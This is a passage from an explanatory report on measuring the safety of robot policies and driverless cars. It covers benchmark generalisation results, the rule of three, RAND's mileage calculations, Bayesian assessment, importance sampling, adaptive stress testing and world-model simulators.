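The agent did far better than trained policies on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects and altered tasks. Chu and colleagues report 87.0% for the agent over eight conditions, and 12.8% for π0.5 over the six for which it has published scores. The agent's program measures where an object is, so it still works when the object has been moved.

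Speed is a serious obstacle to using such agents for control. When X Square Robot tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller in its unfamiliar settings, the model succeeded in 36.2% of trials, slightly more than X Square Robot's own model. But each decision took over 30 seconds, and the simulator was paused during that time, whereas real traffic would keep moving while a car's controller computed its next action.

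Trained policies can also improve quickly once someone has found a weakness. Xiao and colleagues chose scenarios in which all 12 models had failed every time, set some aside for testing, and trained π0.5 on demonstrations of the rest and of variations on them. The model's success rate on the held-out scenarios rose by 72.4 percentage points. Its score under the four-factor combination of disturbances rose by 31.8 points after similar training, compared with 10.9 after training on an existing dataset that varies one factor at a time.

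These are large gains, although they come from only 6 held-out scenarios for new tasks and 11 for combined disturbances. They also required about 5,200 demonstrations for the new tasks and 11,250 for the disturbances. After that training, the model had already seen the kinds of difficulty in the test, though not the exact scenes. The experiment shows that a developer can repair a known weakness, but it doesn't measure how the model would handle a kind of difficulty it hasn't been trained on.

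The strongest results come from real robots. In a good paired comparison using π0.5, Black and colleagues found that a model trained on recordings from about a hundred homes did roughly as well in a home it had not seen as one also trained on recordings from that home. Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model on average more than doubled the performance of other leading VLAs on the company's own generalisation tests.

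These results suggest that such models do more than replay their demonstrations. They don't contradict the low simulator scores, because the developers trained their robots on many examples of the kind of task they then tested, whereas VLA-GAUGE and MolmoSpaces-CommonSense are designed to include tasks and scenes that are scarce in the training data.

### Driving tests built from rare events

Testers can't repeatedly put a car in front of a falling load, so they usually start with recordings. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded scene and outputs a path, but the recorded car stays on its original course regardless. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, usually in a simulator.

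WOD-E2E, the Waymo dataset of rare scenes, is an open-loop test. A model receives the camera images and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters scored several possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. The model's score depends on how close its path is to one of these and on that path's rating. This is fairer than measuring the distance to the path the human driver took, because slowing down and changing lanes may both be good responses to a mattress on the road. But like any open-loop score, it can't show whether the model recovers from its own mistakes.

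Nvidia ran both open-loop and closed-loop tests of Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 driving model that writes out its reasoning before it proposes a path. On difficult recorded scenes, Nvidia reported up to 12% better planning accuracy than a version that outputs only a path. This open-loop measure scores whichever of six sampled paths is closest to the one the human drove, so, like pass@k, it doesn't test whether the model can choose the best path. In closed-loop simulation, where the car follows the path the model chooses, Nvidia reported fewer close encounters with other road users. This result is more relevant to safety, provided that the simulated traffic behaves realistically.

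A test made of rare events doesn't necessarily test performance in new situations. A model may have trained on similar events in WOD-E2E's training portion, though not in the cities reserved for the test. A tester could therefore report four scores, for common and rare kinds of event in familiar and unfamiliar cities. With a single score, readers can't tell whether a model had difficulty with the event or the place. They also can't convert that score into failures per mile without knowing how often each kind of event occurs on the road.

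### How a score can mislead

Overlap with the training data can make a test look harder than it was. Xiao and colleagues couldn't check all the data behind the 12 models and acknowledge that it may include their test tasks. The risk is greater for a coding agent whose language model was trained on much of the public web, because the code of popular robot benchmarks is public too. Testers can reduce the risk by creating scenes after a model's training ends. X Square Robot built its simulator to generate new combinations of objects, layouts and instructions for this purpose.

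The choice of scenes can distort a result in either direction. A company that films 20 attempts and publishes the best one makes its robot look better than it is. Scenes chosen because a model failed in them make the model look worse than it is. It will probably do a little better on a second try by luck, and a developer could mistake this for an improvement. Xiao and colleagues guarded against this by rerunning both the original and the retrained π0.5 from the same new starting positions.

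Many robot tests give partial credit for each completed step, which helps a developer see where a task goes wrong. Partial credit can also make a robot that almost never finishes look moderately capable. In the green booth, DreamZero earned 34 points out of 100 but completed fewer than 5% of the tabletop tasks. X Square Robot found a similar gap with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 85 on finding an object in a drawer but succeeded in 20% of attempts. The missing step may be the one that matters most for safety, such as setting down a pan of boiling water.

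Automatic grading adds its own errors. Guru and colleagues asked four vision-language models to watch videos of robots and decide whether each attempt had succeeded or failed in one of four ways. The best model was right only about 52% of the time on average. Models often reported that a gripper had touched an object when it hadn't. In a simulator, a program can check positions and contacts directly, but with a real robot, a person may have to watch the videos.

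A simulator can also differ from the real world in ways that affect the score. X Square Robot rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation and compared one model's results in the two settings. Across tasks, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84 for partial-credit scores but 0.74 for success. The model put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation. Success rates can also be similar even when the robot behaves quite differently. The model put a spoon in a bowl in 80% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones, but it typically needed many tries to pick up the spoon in simulation and only one in reality.

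Guru and colleagues instead compared five policies on one task. The policies ranked in the same order in the simulator as on the real robots, with a correlation of 0.79. With only five policies, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in nine. Even a dependable ranking would only help someone choose the best policy, which may still fail far too often.

Finally, an average across different conditions depends on how many runs the tester included from each. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time in tidy kitchens and 35% of the time in cluttered ones. A test with equal numbers of both gives an average of 65%. A company that works mostly in show homes, where one kitchen in ten is cluttered, would see 89%, while a family with small children might see close to 35%. The tester should publish the result and the number of runs for each condition, so that anyone who knows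 where the robot will work can weight the results to match.

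## Calculating how much failure-free operation a claim needs

The pavement delivery robot must not wrongly roll off the kerb more than once in a million hours on average. A million hours without this error is not enough to show that the fleet meets this limit, because a fleet exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of running that long without the error, and a fleet with twice the error rate has a 14% chance. An assessor needs an error-free record long enough to make such luck unlikely.

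### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a dangerous failure in one trial, and suppose it is the same in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, assessors rule out any p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

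p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three lets an assessor who has seen no failures in n trials claim with 95% confidence that p, the probability of failure per trial, is below about 3/n. Hours or miles can replace trials.

If a robot succeeds in 20 trials out of 20, its failure probability p could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14, at 95% confidence. The trials therefore support a claim of only about 86% reliability. A claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years for one machine.

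The delivery robot's maker would need three million failure-free hours to support the kerb claim. Its 1,000 robots together work 2.5 million hours a year, so this would take about 14 months. To show directly that the robots cause at most one death in 100 million hours, the maker would need 300 million hours without a death, which would take the same fleet 120 years.

"95% confidence" doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit. It means that a machine above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. Any failure during the test raises the amount of operation needed:

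| Failures during the test | Trials needed to claim a failure rate below p with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p |
| 1 | 4.7/p |
| 2 | 6.3/p |
| 5 | 10.5/p |
| 10 | 17.0/p |

A tester can't ignore a failure and restart the count with the same machine, because even an unreliable machine will eventually run long enough without failing.

The zero-failure test can also fail machines that meet the requirement. A machine whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes only 5% of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate still fails about one test in four. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a machine much safer than required.

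### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It compared the cars with US drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
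| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

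Showing an improvement takes so much longer because the developer has to distinguish two similar rates. If the human rate is h and the car's true rate is c, the number of miles needed is

n = c × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − c))²

Using 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car better to 5%, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference h − c is squared, small improvements take many more miles to prove. The required distance is 11 billion miles for a car that is 20% better than human drivers and 215 billion miles for one that is 5% better.

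Waymo, which runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States, has nearly driven the shortest of the distances required for a claim about deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 100 million more than six months earlier. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused about three deaths over the full distance. The total comes close to supporting a claim that Waymo matches the human death rate only if nobody died in a crash involving one of its cars. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach in roughly another ten months at the same pace. The comparison is loose because Waymo drives in a few cities, while the benchmark covers every US road and includes motorcycles and lorries.

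On an engineers' mailing list in December 2025, one member dismissed the RAND calculation as simplistic and suspected that its authors had chosen numbers to fit their conclusion. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the conclusion was right. He conceded that the calculation assumes the car and its surroundings don't change, which is normally wrong. But this assumption is the best case for the developer, because every past mile then counts in full. A claim that fails even under this assumption is far too optimistic.

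### The arguments from 1993

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one such computer would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

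Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug found and extrapolate from the improvement so far. In an experiment they cite, removing six bugs from a program cut its chance of failure per input from nearly 1 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight computer's target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

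Engineers can also have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

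A test can expose shared failures if they are common, but no feasible test can show that they are rare enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test for a century, see no joint failure and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. It would then estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one.

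The same difficulty arises with the delivery robot. Its model steers the robot off the kerb once in 10,000 hours, and a separate sensor has to catch 99 of every 100 such errors. By the rule of three, the maker needs 300 trials in which the sensor never misses. An engineer could push a robot towards a kerb 300 times in a day, but the sensor has to catch the model's own errors, which may happen in conditions that also impair the sensor, such as glare on wet paving. To see 300 of those errors, the maker would have to run the robots for about three million hours, as long as it would take to test the whole system directly. Splitting a system into parts saves testing only if someone can justify assuming that the parts fail independently.

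Butler and Finelli acknowledge one exception, a system that receives few inputs and can process them quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. An emergency shutdown system might qualify, but a network that adjusts a car's steering many times a second doesn't.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered how much a clean record should change an assessor's mind. Suppose the assessor begins in near ignorance and regards every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of surviving t hours, so a clean record of that length makes high rates much less plausible than low ones. Averaging over all the rates, weighted by their new plausibility, gives

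chance of surviving s more hours = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give about an even chance of a thousand more. A 95% chance of surviving s more hours requires a failure-free record 19 times as long as s.

Suppose an aircraft's control software has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and we knew almost nothing about its reliability beforehand. The chance that it will also run without failing for the 100 million hours a large fleet might fly is about 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that test flying before approval adds almost no support for a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other sources.

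Other authors have often cited Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper as setting a hard limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say they never meant this, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, but the simulator and the automatic checks may be wrong. Some requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, and a later reactor design required one in a billion.

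According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, yet also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

### Counting what the assessor already knows

A natural objection to these arguments is that nobody starts from near ignorance. A car reaches public roads only after design reviews, simulation and track tests, and an assessor who ignores these discards evidence. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

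Bayesian inference normally requires a prior, which gives every possible failure rate a probability before the test begins. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs supported by strong evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the assessor then draws the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

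Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND example. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, with at most g = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The claim to be shown is only that it is as safe as they are, at h = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The calculation goes like this:

1. The remaining 10% of belief could belong to any rate above g. The least favourable place for it is just above h, because such a car fails the claim but is the hardest of all the failing cars to expose by driving.
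2. The odds that the car meets the claim therefore start at 90 to 10, or 9 to 1.
3. Each clean mile favours the safe car slightly. After n of them, the odds are 9 × e^(n(h − g)) to 1.
4. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the odds have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. The method can therefore require more driving than RAND calculated. It also never supports a claim stronger than g, however many miles the car drives without a failure.

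A single death raises the mileage required by Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The assessor said only that the car was probably very safe, and the least favourable reading of this is that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone. Under that reading, one death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal.

The result depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means because it doesn't use machine learning. This is reasonable for failures that the subsystem can prevent. It does little for a car that misunderstands a police officer's hand signals, because that mistake wouldn't trigger an emergency brake.

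Good engineering practice is another possible source of prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it is evidence that software may contain no relevant faults, not that its failure rate is below a particular number. They also complain that hardly anyone records how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. It isn't plausible to start by believing that a learned driving policy has no faults, so most of the prior confidence has to come from the safeguards around the model.

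A developer can also accept modest confidence early on and expose few people at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on staged deployment, in which conservative bounds cover only a limited period ahead, and safe operation during one stage strengthens the prediction for later ones. The t/(t + s) formula suits this approach because a million failure-free miles give little confidence that a fleet will drive a hundred million more without failure, but much more confidence about the next fifty thousand.

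### Using less severe events

Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a developer can measure their rates sooner. Waymo's mileage is already well above the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a 20% reduction in injuries. A safety case can use injuries as a proxy for deaths if the ratio of injuries to deaths is known and stays the same.

The ratio for human drivers may not apply to driverless cars. A driverless car that never tailgates but sometimes fails to recognise an overturned lorry would have few minor crashes, but a high share of its crashes would be fatal. The ratio can also be lower than for human drivers. By Waymo's own count, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, so a much smaller share of their injury crashes are serious. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's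 injury crashes would therefore overestimate the number of serious ones.

Takeovers by a safety driver are a weaker proxy. They are plentiful and usually become rarer as a car improves, but the same happens if the company tests on easier roads or tells its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

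Near misses are closer to the harm. The kerb calculation assumes that a robot rolls off the kerb 1,000 times for each death, so the maker can test for kerb errors in 14 months instead of waiting over a thousand years for evidence about deaths from this hazard. Because the test no longer counts deaths, the assumed ratio needs separate evidence.

### What an update does to old evidence

Every calculation so far assumes that the controller doesn't change, but developers retrain learned controllers continually. Suppose a company's cars drive 100 million miles in six months and the company releases new software every six weeks. Each version then covers about 23 million miles. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound on each version's death rate of about 13 per 100 million miles, twelve times the human rate.

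It would be silly to throw away all the miles from earlier versions, since most updates change little and the developer intends them as improvements. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of the old record survives. In their example, a car has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough for the claim, and the developer then replaces its software:

| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe | Further clean miles needed |
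|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

So a doubt of one in a hundred requires more than a quarter as much testing as the original test. The last row exceeds the 69 million miles the old version needed in all, because the assessor had strong direct grounds to trust the old version and trusts the new one only by comparison with it. If the same design evidence applies to the new version, the assessor should say so and count it.

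The developer therefore needs evidence to support its confidence in an update. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each software change as a repair, documenting it and retesting the parts it affects. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change touches. Retraining a network can alter all its weights at once, so a fix for school buses might change how the car behaves near ambulances, and nobody can rule this out by reading the code. Rerunning old scenes in simulation helps, but it covers only the scenes someone has kept.

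### When conditions change

A car's surroundings can change even if the car doesn't. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a serious failure, 2 million of them in heavy rain. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 100 million miles for this mix of weather. For heavy rain alone, the limit is 3 per 2 million miles, because only those miles tested the car in heavy rain.

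Now the company expands to a wetter city, where a fifth of all driving is in heavy rain. If all the remaining risk lies in rain, the fleet could have up to 30 failures per 100 million miles in that city, ten times the previous limit. Even without expansion, a wet winter or a year of roadworks shifts the mix of driving conditions in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for a move to another city as for an update. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs the same 19 million further miles. An assessor can do better by recording exposure separately for each condition, as in the rain example, because that at least shows where the evidence is thin.

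### Severe events and the heavy tail

The rule of three counts failures without accounting for their severity. A fault that made a car stop on a level crossing in front of a train once in a billion miles, killing 20 people each time, would by itself cause 2 deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the human rate. Yet there is a 76% chance that it would never have occurred in a fleet with Waymo's mileage. A mostly good record can therefore lack any instance of the event that contributes most to the total risk.

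Philip Koopman, who studies driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned that rare situations may have a heavy tail, meaning that each kind almost never occurs but there are so many kinds that together they matter. Two hypothetical cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles can illustrate the effect. Their developers test them for 250 million miles and perfectly fix every kind of surprise they encounter.

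| | 50 kinds of surprise | 50,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 50 million miles | Once in 50 billion miles |
| Average number of times each kind occurs in the test | 5 | 0.005 |
| Surprises left after the fixes | One in about 150 million miles | Still about one in a million miles |

Both developers see about 250 surprises and work equally hard, but only the car with 50 kinds of surprise becomes much safer. With 50,000 kinds, almost every surprise is new, and fixing it removes a problem that would probably not have recurred for decades.

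Rarity makes learning difficult as well as testing. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*. Safety-critical events are so rare in driving that most recorded miles contain no information about them. A developer who collects more ordinary driving therefore adds many miles that are no use for training the model on these events or testing how it handles them.

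### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can use a log of past surprises to estimate how often new kinds will turn up. The method, known as the Good-Turing estimate, comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen

Suppose a fleet has logged 500 surprises, and 120 kinds of surprise appear in the log exactly once. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 120/500, or 24%.

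If we remove one of the 500 surprises from the log, its kind will be missing from the other 499 only if it had occurred once, which is true of 120 of the 500. The next surprise is in much the same position as the removed one, so it has about a 120 in 500 chance of being a new kind, as long as surprises keep arriving from the same mix of conditions.

The estimate differs between the two cars even though each has had 250 surprises. For the car with 50 kinds of surprise, only one or two kinds would appear exactly once, giving an estimate below 1%. If there are 50,000 kinds, nearly all of the 250 surprises would be of a kind seen only once, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

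An assessor can turn the share of surprises expected to be of a new kind into a rate. If the 500 surprises came from 10 million miles, there was one every 20,000 miles on average, and a new kind should turn up about every 83,000 miles. Even if the developer perfectly fixed every kind in the log, about a quarter of the surprises would remain, and adding one nine of reliability requires cutting them to a tenth.

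The estimate depends on how people categorise the events in the log. If they file "mattress on the road" and "sofa on the road" separately, more categories will contain only one event, and the estimate will rise. The developer should therefore group events that the same fix would probably solve, and settle the categories before counting. The estimate also gives every surprise the same weight, so an unfamiliar shopping trolley counts as much as an unfamiliar event that could kill someone. If the log records severity, the assessor can repeat the calculation for the dangerous surprises alone, although there may be too few for a precise answer.

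## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trips at once without putting anyone at risk, so developers use simulators to look for failures that road testing would take decades to reveal. But if they randomly sample ordinary traffic, they still need an enormous number of runs.

### What random testing costs

Suppose one simulated run in a million ends in a crash. If p is the chance of a crash in one run, a tester expects Np crashes in N runs. The actual count will typically differ from this by about √(Np), so the relative error ε of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). Solving for N gives

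N ≈ 1/(pε²)

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) use this relation in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* to show why random testing takes so many runs. An estimate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, which takes 100 million runs. That estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly four times as many runs.

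If each run covers 30 seconds of driving, 100 million runs cover about 95 years. A thousand computers working in real time would finish in five weeks. A large company could afford that, but estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure equally well would take the same computers 95 years.

Three million runs without a crash would support a claim, by the rule of three, that the crash probability p is below one in a million. But developers need to see some crashes to learn what goes wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the likeliest failure, and estimating how likely failure is overall. A method that works well for one aim can be useless for another.

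### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in operation, then corrects for this when calculating the failure probability:

estimate = (1/N) × sum over all runs of f(x) · o(x)/t(x)

Here x is everything that varies at random in a run, such as the weather and other people's movements, and f(x) is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The run's weight is o(x)/t(x), where o(x) is the probability of x in operation and t(x) is its probability in the test.

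Take the delivery robot approaching a kerb:

1. In operation, one approach in 1,000 has low sun glaring off wet paving. The tester includes glare in half of the simulated approaches.
2. A run with glare therefore has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A run without glare has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2.
3. In 20,000 runs, the robot rolls off the kerb in 100 of the 10,000 with glare and in none of the others.
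4. The weighted failures add up to 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. Dividing by 20,000 gives an estimate of one failure in 100,000 approaches.

Random testing would have needed about 10 million runs to match the accelerated test's precision. Without the weights that correct for oversampling failures, the tester would report one failure in 200 approaches, 500 times the correct rate of one in 100,000. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that probabilities from accelerated tests can mislead in this way.

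The method is much less precise for dangers that the tester hasn't made more common. Suppose the robot also rolls off the kerb once in a million approaches without glare. The 10,000 runs without glare will probably contain no such failure, so the estimate will be slightly too low. But they have a 1% chance of containing one, which would raise the estimate elevenfold because it has a weight of 2.

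Weights also become erratic when a scene has many random choices, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If a run involves 50 choices and the test makes each outcome twice as likely as in operation, the run's weight is about 10⁻¹⁵. A single run with a much larger weight can then outweigh all the others. Liu and Feng (2022) note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and say this is why most such tests cover only short scenes with few road users.

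Testers can use simulation results to find dangerous conditions instead of guessing them. O'Kelly and colleagues started by simulating ordinary highway traffic. They picked out the runs in which the car came closest to a collision and shifted the test conditions towards those runs. Repeating this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. The gain is much smaller than in the kerb example, where a single condition explained nearly all the failures.

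### The likeliest path to a crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) expresses the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

where each s is a state of the simulation, each a is something the surroundings do, and E is the set of failures. The probability matters because a crash is almost always possible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so finding it tells the developer little.

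*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the search as a loop:

1. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian walking a little faster or a sensor misjudging a distance.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the controller respond.
3. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The algorithm converts these into a reward, which is higher for probable disturbances and includes a penalty if the run ends without a failure.
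5. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to choose better disturbances in later runs.

For example, one crash might require a single event with a probability of one in a million. Another might require four mild disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten. The second path has a probability of one in 10,000, so the search should prefer it.

If the reward is badly balanced, the search algorithm may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never reach a crash, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Testers often add a hint, such as a reward for bringing a car and a pedestrian closer together. In a simulated road crossing, Koren and Kochenderfer's Go-Explore method found failures without this hint in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

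Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, while the FAA was developing it. They searched for likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft. In a second version of the method, they ran ACAS X and the older system side by side and searched for situations where only ACAS X failed. The same comparison would suit a retrained driving model.

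The failure rate is the total probability of all the paths that lead to failure, so it can be far higher than the probability of the most likely one. That path could have a probability of one in a billion while a million others, each ten times less likely, together cause a crash in one run out of 10,000. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses one statistical model, fitted to the simulations run so far, both to search for failures and to estimate their total probability.

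### Training dangerous traffic

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained virtual vehicles to perform dangerous manoeuvres that a self-driving car would rarely meet on the road. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes the experiments, in which a real self-driving car drove on two test tracks while software added these vehicles to what the car perceived.

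The researchers used dense reinforcement learning, which removes the long stretches of uneventful driving from the training data. Liu and Feng explain that learning algorithms adjust a network using an average over many samples, so if only one sample in a million contains information about crashes, the others add noise that hides it. They prove that leaving out the uninformative samples doesn't change the average. Under an independence assumption, it also reduces the variance at least a millionfold in this case. The remaining data must include near misses as well as crashes, so the network can learn what separates them.

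Michigan Engineering reports that the method can cut test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, though it gives a factor of one thousand in its headline and also mentions "thousands of times" in the article. Even the lowest of these figures is much larger than the speed-up O'Kelly and colleagues achieved. But a speed-up measures how much less testing it takes to learn about a car's failures in a given traffic model, so it could be just as large if the virtual drivers behaved quite unlike real ones.

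Researchers have continued to develop the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies it to test environments that adapt during testing. Rewards in reinforcement learning are often too infrequent to learn from, so *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes a continuous measure of risk as extra guidance.

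### World models as test tracks

In a conventional simulator, engineers build each object and program how it moves. A world model predicts how a scene will change, so engineers can use it to test a controller in scenes that nobody has built by hand.

Waymo introduced such a simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the data its cars' sensors would record, including camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can steer it in three ways:

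- **Driving actions.** They can replay a recorded trip but make the car do something else, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded.
- **Scene layout.** They can change the road and the traffic signals, or place other road users where they want them.
- **Language.** They can ask for fog, for night or for an entirely new scene.

Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company says that most simulation models in the industry learn only from the developer's own road recordings, whereas Genie 3's videos let Waymo's engineers simulate events that its fleet has never recorded. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with camera and lidar data.

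Waymo's announcement contains many videos but no measurement of how closely the car's behaviour in the model matches its behaviour on the road. A scene can look convincing to a person even if the simulated lidar is wrong in a way that changes the car's decisions.

Google DeepMind did make such a comparison for robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). Its researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 by training it on robot recordings. The adapted model takes images from a robot's four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, then generates the images that should follow. The robot's control policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

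The researchers compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the versions accurately. To test unfamiliar scenes, the researchers used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object the robot had to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects.

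For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. The video model correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance most and the soft toys least. To measure ranking error, the researchers compared each condition with those the model had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest real difference in success rate. These differences averaged 0.06, or six percentage points.

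This is good evidence that the video model can help a developer choose between policies and find which changes cause trouble, but much weaker evidence that it can predict a failure rate. The correlation covers only a handful of conditions, and the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the predicted rates are accurate, because a simulator that halved every failure rate would still correlate perfectly with reality.

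The researchers also used the video model to look for unsafe behaviour. When they told a simulated robot to grab a red block quickly, its gripper touched a person's hand. Another simulated robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

### From a possible failure to a failure rate

The laptop experiment shows that one confirmed example proves a failure is possible. A simulator with realistic physics and road users can also estimate how likely the controller is to fail in each kind of situation. But the overall failure rate also depends on how often those situations occur, which we can learn only from real operation.

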